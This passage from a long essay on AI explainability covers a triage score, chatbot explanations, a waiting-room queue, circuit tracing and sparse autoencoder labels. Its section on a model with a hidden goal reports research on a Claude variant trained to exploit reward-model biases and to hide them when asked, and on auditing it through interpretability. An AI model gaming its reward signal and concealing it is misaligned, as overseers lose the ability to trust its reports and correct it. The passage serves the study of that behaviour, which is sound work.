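s = 1.0 (ECG abnormal) + 1.0 (troponin elevated) + 0.5 (age over 65) − 1.0 (clear non-cardiac cause)

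Each item in brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if not, and the clinic fast-tracks the patient if s is at least 2. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.

A nurse, Priya, enters the details of a patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG and no clear non-cardiac cause. The troponin result has not arrived, so she leaves that field at 0:

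s = 1.0 + 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.5

The patient does not qualify. Then the laboratory reports that troponin is elevated, and Priya changes that one field:

s = 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 − 0 = 2.5

Now the patient qualifies. When the physician, Dana, asks why, Priya answers that the ECG is abnormal and troponin is elevated. Dana can check this on the form. She can also work out what a normal troponin result would have meant, because that field always changes the score by exactly 1.

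Priya was right to leave out the patient's age. Four yes-or-no items allow only sixteen combinations, and the following table covers them all.

| ECG abnormal | Troponin elevated | Clear non-cardiac cause | Score at 65 or under | Score over 65 | Decision at either age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | 0.5 | no fast-track |
| yes | no | no | 1 | 1.5 | no fast-track |
| no | yes | no | 1 | 1.5 | no fast-track |
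| yes | yes | no | 2 | 2.5 | **fast-track** |
| no | no | yes | −1 | −0.5 | no fast-track |
| yes | no | yes | 0 | 0.5 | no fast-track |
| no | yes | yes | 0 | 0.5 | no fast-track |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1.5 | no fast-track |

The clinic fast-tracks a patient only if both findings are present and there is no clear non-cardiac cause. Age never changes the decision, because the other three items always add up to a whole number and the extra 0.5 for age can't raise a score of 1 to 2.

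Pafla and colleagues don't mention this. The formula misleads anyone who reads the weights without working through the cases, because age appears to count half as much as an abnormal ECG. A doctor might feel reassured that the clinic takes extra care with older patients, and a 50-year-old might complain that it favours them, but both would be wrong. The weights and the threshold are the entire decision procedure, so the weights are perfectly faithful, but people can still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

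On the other hand, anyone with a pencil can find the mistake in a few minutes, without access to the person who designed the score. They can also work out what a change would do before the clinic makes it. For example, if the clinic lowered the threshold to 1.5, age would decide the outcome in the three rows where the scores are 1 and 1.5. One of these rows is for patients with both findings but also a clear non-cardiac cause, and the staff may not want to fast-track those patients at any age.

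This is easy because the rule is small. A score with forty yes-or-no items would have about a trillion combinations. The staff could still see how much each item added to the score, but they couldn't list every case to check whether a given item ever affected a decision. The test is therefore a matter of degree, and a system can pass it for one question and fail it for another.

A rule can also pass the test and still be medically unsound, because passing requires only that people can find out whether the rule is right and object if it isn't. Some heart attacks raise troponin while the ECG looks normal, and the table shows that a patient with elevated troponin alone does not qualify at any age. The form has no entry for "pending", so a missing result counts as normal. A patient who turns grey and sweaty in the waiting room keeps the same score, because none of the four items covers those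 signs.

The missing entry for "pending" also exposes a tension in the test. Pafla and colleagues follow Dourish in warning designers against a single fixed set of categories, but the score is dependable because its categories are fixed. They call the score explainable to the staff because its items match the categories the staff already work with. When the items no longer match, the staff have to be able to change the form, and to do so openly, or their colleagues will keep predicting decisions from the old version.

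### "It depends on the overall picture"

Later in the example, the clinic adds a chatbot. The staff paste in the same information, and the chatbot recommends fast-tracking, citing age and the ECG and treating troponin as uncertain. Dana asks what exactly would reverse the recommendation, and it answers that a normal troponin result and a less worrying ECG together could. She then asks what would happen if she changed only troponin, from elevated to normal. "It depends on the overall picture," the chatbot replies, adding that it would still lean towards fast-tracking. When Priya enters the elevated result and asks again, the recommendation and the reasons shift, but the staff have no fixed set of factors to check the new answer against.

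Dana wanted to know how one change would affect the result, but she only got more text. Pafla and colleagues accept that a chatbot may respond consistently to such changes, but point out that nothing guarantees it. They add that a chatbot can make matters worse when it is added to a system whose rule people could have understood directly, because its text can hide the rule.

The chatbot's reply still has some value. Doctors also say that a decision depends on the overall picture, and often it does. A system that considers more than four items might well make better decisions than the score. The staff can also test the prediction "still lean towards fast-tracking". They could submit all sixteen cases in a fixed wording, twenty times each, and count the recommendations. From these 320 answers they would learn a good deal about the chatbot, including whether age affects its recommendations.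 But they would learn this only for that wording and that version of the model. A colleague who phrases the case differently may get different results, and so may everyone after the company updates the model, whereas the score changes only when the clinic changes it.

A language model could also write a rule instead of replacing one. In *Co-Disclosing the Computer*, Rost (2026) imagines someone sketching a garden on a tablet while a model adds controls to the drawing, including a slider that shows the garden changing from spring to autumn. Rost also builds on Dourish but draws almost the opposite lesson, welcoming an interface that the model keeps rebuilding as the user's purpose develops. The user can probe the slider because the code behind it has a definite effect, but a control that may be different tomorrow is a poor basis for holding anyone to account. The clinic could instead have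 a model write a form with four checkboxes and then keep the form unchanged. The staff would again have a rule they can inspect, and the model would have no part in applying it.

Pafla and colleagues see promise in giving models explicit intermediate steps that users can edit, as some working prototypes already do.

### A queue falls apart

In the clinic, one person's explanation has to satisfy one colleague, but Pafla and colleagues also invent a case in which a roomful of strangers needs an explanation. Kai takes ticket 18 in a waiting room. The screen shows 7 and 9, then 31, 27 and 44. People wonder whether it is broken. Some go to the desk to argue their case, and others stand near the entrance so they won't miss their turn. An AI assistant then displays the message "Triage override applied" with a list of reasons, such as stronger symptoms and higher risk. People keep arguing, and they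 ask who decides what is serious and how many more exceptions there will be.

Then Mae, the senior clerk, comes out and tells everyone that there has been a bus accident and that the next two calls will also be emergencies. After that, the clinic will go back to ticket order. She points to a banner on the screen, which shows that two priority cases are in progress and that the next ticket will be number 10. She adds that the banner will appear whenever the clinic makes an exception, and that anyone who starts to feel worse should come to the desk. When the clinic calls number 10 on the screen, people sit down again.

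Pafla and colleagues call this a public explanation. Mae makes clear to everyone at once what is going on, what will happen next and what they can do about it, without saying how the assistant ranked the patients. It is reasonable to say, as they do, that she also brings the queue back into existence, because a queue, like a stadium wave, exists only as long as people take part in it.

The example rests on a theory of communication. On the simplest account, the code model, a speaker turns a thought into words and a listener turns the words back into the thought. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people communicate by giving evidence of an intention that they want others to recognise. A dinner guest who glances at her watch may just want to know the time. If she holds up her wrist and stares at the watch until her host notices, she is telling him that she would like to leave. He understands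 because she has made it obvious that she wants him to see. This deliberate showing is called ostension.

Thom Scott-Phillips, on whom Pafla and colleagues also draw, stresses that words and behaviour alone don't determine what someone means by them. In the waiting room, the same sequence of numbers could result from triage, a software fault, favouritism or a new policy. The assistant's list of reasons doesn't show which of these is the cause, since a faulty or unfair system could display the same list. Mae addresses the whole room, so everyone knows what she wants them to understand and knows that the others have heard it too. Knowing that the others have heard it matters in a queue, because waiting your turn makes little sense if you expect them to push ahead.

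But Mae differs from the assistant in several ways. She names the cause, limits the exceptions to two, states the rule that will apply afterwards and explains how to recognise the next exception. The assistant's message only partly explains the cause and does none of the rest. Mae is also a person, with authority over the desk. Since Pafla and colleagues wrote the crowd's reactions themselves, the example can't show which of these differences restored order. A fairer comparison would be with a screen that displayed her exact words. Travellers often wait calmly in front of a departure board that gives the reason for a delay and a new time, even with no staff in sight, so the content of the announcement may account for much of the calm.

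The announcement also has to be true. If the screen called 52 straight after number 10, Mae would have made things worse. She can promise two exceptions only if she knows how the system will choose the next patients or can overrule it. The banner has to come from the software that calls the numbers, for the same reason that the copier's account had to come from the copying software. Patients can do without an explanation of the system's inner workings only because someone at the clinic knows enough about those workings to keep the promises they make.

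### Would more context be enough?

Pafla and colleagues raise the objection that the assistant simply lacked information. With a video feed of the waiting room, news of local emergencies and some background on bus accidents, it could have announced the accident in much the same words as Mae. They grant that the announcement could have restored the queue if people had paid attention to it.

They reply that more context helps only to the extent that it lets the system take part in the situation as Mae does. What happens in the room constrains her, and she responds to it. She also has "skin in the game", by which they mean that she acts in the public situation she is helping to organise and bears the consequences. If her announcement is false, the angry patients will come to her desk. They argue that a model with more training data and longer inputs covers more facts but only models what a person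 in Mae's position would say.

Pafla and colleagues are right about one of the reply's two requirements: it matters whether a system can take part. A model that receives every fact about the room but can only produce a paragraph can't keep a promise about the next two calls. Engineers could address this by letting the assistant control the banner, detect that people are still standing, try a different announcement and pass complaints on to the staff. This requires more than a longer prompt, but it doesn't require a body or a life outside the clinic.

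Their own example of the score counts against the requirement to bear consequences, because they call the score explainable even though it has nothing at stake. The patients do need someone who answers for the decisions, but that can be the clinic, whether the announcement comes from Mae or from a program. Mae could lose her job or face an angry patient over a false promise, which gives people a reason to believe her. But believing an announcement is different from understanding it, and a long record of accurate banners could also give people a reason to believe them.

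Pafla and colleagues also doubt that benchmarks could show whether a system has the right competence. They argue that once someone can write a test down, developers can scale their models up until they pass it, and a model that answers questions about queues correctly may still be unable to keep a queue going. This is a good reason to distrust written questions, but a clinic could also measure the queue itself. On busy days it could alternate between announcements by Mae and by the assistant, and count how many people left their seats, came to the desk to argue or gave up and went home. If the assistant did as well as Mae over several months, including on days when something unfamiliar went wrong, it would be hard to say what it still lacked as a source of public explanations.

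## What circuit tracing shows about a single answer

Someone at Mae's clinic has to understand the queue software well enough to keep the promises she makes. Researchers come closest to that kind of understanding of a language model with circuit tracing, which maps the steps inside the model that led to one output token. Anthropic published the method in two papers in March 2025. Pafla and colleagues use them as their main example of what goes wrong when people try to explain an answer by looking inside the model.

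### Neurons that mix meanings

In each layer of a transformer, the operation that transforms each token's list separately uses many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and outputs a number. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things instead of a single concept such as Texas or spoiled food. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

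For example, two neurons can represent three concepts. Suppose "Texas" switches on the first neuron, "bacteria" the second, and "violin" both. The first neuron alone isn't enough to tell Texas from violins, but the two together are. The scheme fails when a text mentions both Texas and bacteria, because both neurons switch on, just as they do for "violin". Such mix-ups do little harm as long as most concepts are absent from most texts.

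### A more readable substitute

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, took advantage of this sparseness. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to do the neurons' job with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units are the features. At layer ℓ, the transcoder takes the model's list of numbers for a token, x(ℓ), and computes how active each feature is:

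a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) × x(ℓ))

E(ℓ) is a table of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The active features then have to reproduce y(ℓ), the output of the neurons at that layer. "Cross-layer" means that features from earlier layers can help:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) × a(1) + D(2→ℓ) × a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) × a(ℓ)

Each D is another table of learned weights, which sets what the features of one layer contribute to another. Training adjusts all the tables to make the following sum as small as possible:

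Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ)

The first part, summed over the layers, is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the substitute's output is from the neurons' output. The second part, summed over all features, is a penalty for using many features at once. Here aᵢ is the activity of feature i and ‖dᵢ‖ is the size of its contributions. The tanh function is 0 for an inactive feature and levels off at 1 for a strongly active one, so the penalty roughly counts active features. The researchers choose the constants c and λ. A higher λ leaves fewer active features to interpret but makes the substitute less accurate.

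Researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Their largest transcoder for it had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was still about 22%. To label a feature, a researcher reads passages of text in which it is active and checks which output tokens it makes more likely. These labels may not describe the model's own concepts.

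### Drawing the graph

If the transcoder replaces the neurons, its errors build up from layer to layer. In a test on a smaller research model with 18 layers, the substitute's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a special version for each prompt. They copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones, and add corrections for the transcoder's errors at every layer. The corrections guarantee that this version gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is no evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

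The attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected version. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the candidates for the next token, and the corrections, which researchers call error nodes. The strength of an edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of the source and w(s→t) is the total weight of the paths between them. With the attention patterns fixed, a feature's input is just the sum of its incoming edges. If the Texas features added 3 to the input of a "say Austin" feature, the capital features 2 and an error node 1, the researchers could attribute half of the input to Texas.

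Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so most of the graph has to go. To decide what to keep, the researchers make all edges positive, scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1, and put them in a table A. They then compute

B = A + A² + A³ + …

A contains the direct influences, A² the influences through one intermediate node, and so on, so B measures each node's total effect on the output through all routes. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They call the thresholds arbitrary. For one prompt about an acronym, a strict threshold left 27 nodes and a lenient one left 236, and the features in the smaller graph accounted for much less of the computation.

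In the last step, researchers manually combine features that play a similar role into a supernode. In another acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts, but only the word's initial D mattered, so the researchers grouped them into one box. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to form these groups automatically, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. The diagrams in the papers, with perhaps ten boxes, are therefore human summaries of graphs that still had hundreds of nodes after pruning.

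### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first, then of its capital. The model could have done something similar, or it could have learned from its training text that "Austin" tends to follow "capital" and "Dallas".

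The graph contained both a route through Texas and a direct one. On the first route, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and "capital" features activated "say a capital" features. These two paths came together in features that promoted the token "Austin". Other edges ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The graph describes a substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested it by changing activations in the original model, and they fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

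In the best-known test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain unless the later steps used the state to find the capital. The researchers also swapped in places that were not US states. For some of these swaps to work, they had to activate the new features more strongly, possibly because those features fit less naturally into the same sequence of steps.

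Some of the other confirmations are weaker evidence, because the researchers hold the altered values fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees certain effects that the graph predicts before that layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues switched off individual features and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs put the effects in exactly the right order. But when they made the same changes to the corrected substitute and the original model, the two models' responses diverged over later layers. The graphs are therefore better at predicting effects a few steps ahead than effects at the end of a long chain.

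### A quarter of the prompts

Pafla and colleagues report that circuit tracing gives interpretable graphs for about 35% of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic give a lower figure, writing that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal estimate of how often the researchers felt they had learned something, which they say is hard to quantify. Even when the graphs did give insight, they say, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The correction makes the practical obstacle somewhat larger than Pafla and colleagues thought.

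Their remark that the method does not permit counterfactual inspection is too strong, though. Replacing Texas with California is a counterfactual test, and so is comparing the graph for Dallas with the one for Oakland. Ameisen and colleagues describe a narrower limitation. A graph normally shows only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature that stayed inactive. Claude, for instance, has "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, other features suppress them and Claude answers basketball. A graph of that answer would leave out the suppressed features, although Claude might have declined to answer if they had been active. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. So people can inspect counterfactuals, but they first need some idea of which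 contrast to try.

Error nodes cause a different kind of failure. Nobody can interpret them or trace what led to them, so a path that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for password-stealing software, scrambling the spelling and capitals of the request. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

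Holding attention patterns fixed also leaves much unexplained. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph correctly attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model drew on that word rather than another. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, without showing how the model picked out 1945.

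The work is also slow. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can often spot the main mechanisms in ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, and testing takes more time. Anthropic estimated that even prompts of tens of words take a few hours, while current models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Each graph also explains only one token of the reply.

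Before anyone can trace a circuit, someone has to train a transcoder for the model. For Google's open Gemma 2 models, Ameisen and colleagues estimated that this would take 210 hours on one H100, a powerful data-centre chip, for the version with 2 billion weights, and 3,844 hours, or 160 days, for the version with 9 billion. A developer can run many chips at once and spread that computing time over thousands of graphs, but a user with one question cannot.

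### What has changed since

Researchers have made the most progress on attention. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split up the scores that determine where a model attends. A layer contains many attention heads, each with its own pattern. For a given head, the score between a token and an earlier one is

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ × bⱼ × m(i, j) + terms for biases and errors

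where aᵢ is the activity of feature i at the later token, bⱼ is the activity of feature j at the earlier one, and m(i, j) measures how well the two match for that head. With 200 active features on each side there are 40,000 pairs, so the researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

This supplied the two missing explanations. In the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads matched names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from what those heads could match, the model suggested common aunt names instead of Sally. In the multiple-choice question, heads attended to features that marked an option as correct, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. But error nodes prevented the researchers from tracing how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Another drawback is that contributions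 through the neurons no longer simply add up, because Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with a related kind of sparse network to keep track of the heads.

Explaining attention is still not routine. In February 2026, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues offered a new way to do it in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, and said the field lacked such tools. *DifFRACT* (June 2026) extended circuit tracing to an image generator but again treated attention patterns as constants. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) includes attention and neurons in one graph without a separately trained substitute.

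Another approach is to change the model so that there is less to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained a model to attend to fewer tokens and compared it with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Across ten graphs, about a sixteenth as many pairs of tokens accounted for 90% of the attention effects in the sparser model. This is useful for someone who can choose which model to deploy, but it does not explain an answer that an ordinary model has already given.

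Open tools have made tracing much easier to try. *circuit-tracer*, a free software package, builds graphs, displays them in a browser and lets people change features to test them. In a 2025 review of the field, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors from five organisations counted over 7,000 graphs that people had made on the public website Neuronpedia, mostly of small open models. They compare a graph to an execution trace, a record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but researchers need many prompts to learn how the model adds in general. They also say that error nodes often block the important paths.

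Computing a graph is now a minor part of the work, and interpreting it takes longer. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) needed 20 minutes on one H100 to compute a graph for a simple question about a picture. Automation has started to help with interpretation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features into supernodes according to how they respond to a series of test prompts. The evidence for this method covers only short factual prompts on a model with 2 billion weights, according to *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post about it. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead learns which parts of a model matter for an output. It scored higher than gradient methods in all ten comparisons when applied to whole attention heads and neuron layers, but it identifies important parts without explaining what they do.

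Some researchers train a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences instead of building a graph. This would suit someone who doesn't want to read hundreds of nodes. But the description is generated text and can be plausible without being faithful, so someone still has to check it by changing the activations and watching the output.

Two of the limits from 2025 have eased. Attention no longer has to be held fixed, and the labour is falling, at least for small models and short prompts. Error nodes remain, and each trace still covers only one token of one reply. The estimated success rate of a quarter applies to the original method on a single model, so we can't use it to judge how often the newer methods succeed.

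### A graph for the rice

Suppose someone traced the word "throw" in the chatbot's advice about the rice. A good graph might show a path from "cooked rice" and "overnight" through features for bacterial growth to the advice. Or it might show that "still safe to eat" led almost directly to a warning, whatever the food. Which path produced the advice is the causal question raised at the start, and a graph backed by interventions can answer it better than a saliency map or the chatbot's own reasons can.

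The graph would not show whether the advice is right. The person can find out whether refrigeration would have changed the answer by editing the question and sending it again, which takes seconds. They also couldn't make the graph without the model's weights.

Graphs are unusually useful for answering some questions. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues found that the familiar name had weakly activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" ones. When they suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. Readers still have to look up the reference to know whether it is real, but the finding suggests a general rule of checking a chatbot's references even when it evidently has information about the person concerned. One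 case is weak support for such a rule, so researchers would have to test it on many names. Still, users can benefit from the rule without seeing a graph, and Pafla and colleagues give too little credit to this indirect benefit.

They are right about the direct route, because people deciding what to do with an answer can't routinely use a graph today. Part of the obstacle is the work of labelling and testing, and that part may shrink quickly if AI systems take over the work. But graphs that took less work to make would still show what caused an answer, while many users want to know about its subject, such as rice.

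### The model with a hidden goal

Defenders of circuit tracing can reply that it was meant for developers and auditors, not everyday users. Pafla and colleagues accept this, and object only to assuming that a method valuable for auditing and debugging must also explain answers to users.

Lindsey and colleagues describe a case where the method helped with this kind of work. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude to exploit the known biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. These invented biases included favouring recipes that contain chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Training also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, so it did not disclose them when asked.

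Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder on this model and found a feature that was active in texts about the biases. The feature was also active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one of the 100 when they removed the conversation format. The goal had become part of how the model behaved as an assistant. When they suppressed this and related features, the chance that the model would start an extra verse about its own poem fell from about 48% to 12%. In a conversation about law schools, the share of replies that ended with advice to call the emergency number 911 fell from 42% to 6%, and the share that ended with a reminder to vote fell from 56% to 0%.

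When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "chocolate", but in this case the graph showed that most of the influence came from ordinary cooking features. Training had apparently tied the habit directly to recipes, as well as teaching the model the general goal. Suppressing the bias features was enough to change this answer to "vegetables", but a developer who wanted to remove the habit altogether would now know to check the cooking features too, which questioning the model would hardly have revealed.

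The researchers knew from the start that the model had a hidden goal and what it was. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know this, and would have to recognise a suspicious feature among millions. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so an audit that finds nothing should only slightly reduce suspicion of the model.

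## Whether the concepts found inside a model are the model's own

An auditor who searches millions of features for a suspicious one depends on labels written by people or other language models. Pafla and colleagues object that a label such as "Texas" may reflect the researchers' way of dividing up the world instead of the model's. This ontological obstacle would remain even if researchers could trace a circuit quickly, easily and completely.

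### Reading one's own labels back

The objection comes from *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), by the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. Corazzon's *Brian Cantwell Smith On the Origins of Objects* reproduces Smith's definition of an inscription error. A theorist makes this error when they take assumptions about what exists, impose them on a computer system or its task, and then read them back off the system "as if that constituted an independent empirical discovery". Smith later preferred the term "pre-emptive registration", because to register the world is to take it as consisting of certain things.

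*A flexible, sloppy blob?* (Ross, 2023) illustrates the inscription error with face recognition. When programmers build constraints about faces into a program, people will say that it "responds to faces", although only its users have a concept of a face. A deep-learning system might instead form its own concept of a face from patterns of colour, contrast and shadow. Anyone who mistakes the first kind of program for the second has made the error.

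Language models are closer to the second kind, since nobody wrote "Texas" into Claude. But the tools researchers use to study a model can still introduce the error. In circuit tracing, researchers choose the transcoder's size and its penalty on active features, then name the features and merge them into supernodes. Pafla and colleagues focus on the merging, which they call ontological scaffolding. They find it somewhat ironic, because neural networks succeeded partly because programmers no longer had to supply categories, and interpretability researchers are now putting categories back.

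They also take from Smith the idea of an ontological wall, meaning the limits people run into because they have already divided a situation into objects, properties and relations. Smith accepted that some such division is always necessary, so researchers can name a feature without making an error. They err only if they present as a finding something that their own choices guaranteed. They can test for this by changing those choices, applying the method to an untrained network, and checking whether a different account would fit equally well.

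### Six units or nine

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) varied the number of features in sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reproduce the activations they take in. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is the only such set (unique), leaves nothing out (complete), and has no units that divide into smaller ones (atomic).

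They explain the difficulty with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary, or set of available features, could have six, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Both can describe every coloured shape perfectly, but the small dictionary needs two active features for a blue square and the larger one needs one. Because training the dictionary penalises active features, it favours the nine combinations, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

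To find out whether this happens in real models, Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for a Gemma 2 model, with 16,384 and 32,768. They took features from a larger dictionary and added them to a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary then reproduced the activations more accurately, the added feature had supplied missing information. If it became less accurate, the feature had duplicated something already there. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted features by how closely they matched:

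similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the directions that the two features contribute to the activations. The result is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In GPT-2, features whose closest match scored below 0.7 tended to improve the smaller dictionary, and features with closer matches tended to make it worse. The researchers used a threshold of 0.4 for Gemma. They chose both thresholds after exploring the data, so even this comparison depended partly on their judgement.

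The larger dictionaries contained information that the smaller ones lacked. They also split broad features into narrower ones. Earlier researchers had seen the same thing when a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, became three. Other features in the larger dictionaries each resembled a combination of several features from the smaller ones, as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square". When Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the features' directions, it split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They concluded that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and advised researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

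The missing information is weak evidence against the labels, because a dictionary can leave out some concepts without inventing the ones it includes. The Einstein result is a more serious problem, because a researcher who finds an "Einstein" feature can't conclude that the model treats Einstein as a single unit. Still, the feature responds to Einstein and not to violins, and that difference doesn't come from the choice of dictionary size.

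Labels can also be wrong about when a feature is active. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues described this problem, which they called feature absorption, in features for the first letter of a word. A feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" was not active on the word "short", because a narrower feature for "short" carried that information instead. Someone who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the model had not detected the S.

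Even the random numbers at the start of training affect which features an autoencoder finds. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, an open model, and changed only the random seed. The autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. Better methods reduce some of these problems. Xiangchen Song and colleagues reported an average similarity of 0.80 between runs with well-chosen designs, although they used a different measure, and training nested dictionaries of several sizes together reduces absorption. But in October 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* still reported features with hidden mixtures of meanings and features that duplicated others.

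### Tidy features from an untrained network

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights. They also trained them on copies of the models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, which erased everything the models had learned. A language model then wrote a label for each feature, and the researchers scored the labels by how well they could be used to predict where the feature would be active in new text. In many settings, labels for the random networks' features scored about as well as labels for the trained networks' features.

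Text has a structure of its own, and a network with random weights preserves some of it. Every occurrence of "rice" starts as the same list of numbers, so the random calculations that follow can still leave a recognisable trace of the word. An autoencoder can pick up that trace, and "rice" will be an accurate label for it, but the label describes the text and is not evidence of what the model has learned.

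Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routinely comparing results with random networks and measuring how abstract the features are. A feature that responds only to the word "rice" could appear in a random network, but one that responds to spoiled milk, warm chicken and last night's rice probably results from training, since these phrases have few words in common.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the trained language model and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. These autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones on common tests, including one of editing the model's behaviour. So a high score on such tests is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own units. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to catching an inscription error, because researchers who looked only at the scores would have credited the model with concepts that their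 method could have produced anyway.

### Two readings of one small network

Suppose now that researchers have found real units. There may still be more than one account of what the units do. Take a tiny network with two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, that computes

h = A + B

k = max(0, A + B − 1)

output = h − 2k

| A | B | h | k | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
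| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two descriptions fit every row. A logician might say that h detects "at least one", k detects "both", and the output means "at least one but not both". Someone thinking in arithmetic might say that h counts the ones, k is the carry, and the output is the last digit of the sum in binary, where 1 + 1 is written 10.

An intervention can help us choose between the two accounts. If we force h to 2 and leave k at 0, the output is 2, as the arithmetical account predicts. The logical account predicts an ordinary "yes", which is 1. But if a researcher checks only whether the output is above zero, both accounts pass this test, and they also pass for every other combination of h and k. The intervention therefore rules out the logical account only if the researcher compares exact values.

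Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that this kind of ambiguity is common in small networks. They trained networks on simple logical functions and listed every candidate explanation, which is feasible only at that scale. Several different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. When they instead started with a proposed algorithm and looked for it in the network, they found that several algorithms could match the same network and that one algorithm could match it in several places.

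Nobody can list every explanation of a large language model, so we don't know how much ambiguity remains. A larger network has room for more alternative explanations, but it also performs many more tasks, and researchers can use each task to tell competing explanations apart. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique, since for some purposes it may be enough that it predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it.

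### What interventions can settle

The Dallas experiment meets that standard better than the labelling scores do. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels before they intervened, so the intervention could have shown the labels to be wrong. They chose the word "Texas", but the change in the answer came from the model. An autoencoder may find tidy features in a random network, but replacing Texas with California there could not produce the answer "Sacramento", because the network has learned no capitals.

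Smith's theory helps explain why this matters. He thought that people construct objects, but that doing so is useful only in some kinds of world. Ross illustrates the idea with prices. If a pizzeria in Cork raises its prices, this affects the prices of other fast food nearby, barely affects clothes prices in Dublin and has no effect in Cape Town, so a buyer benefits from distinguishing pizza from clothes and Cork from Cape Town. These distinctions would be useless if all prices moved rigidly together. Smith called the looseness that makes them useful "flex".

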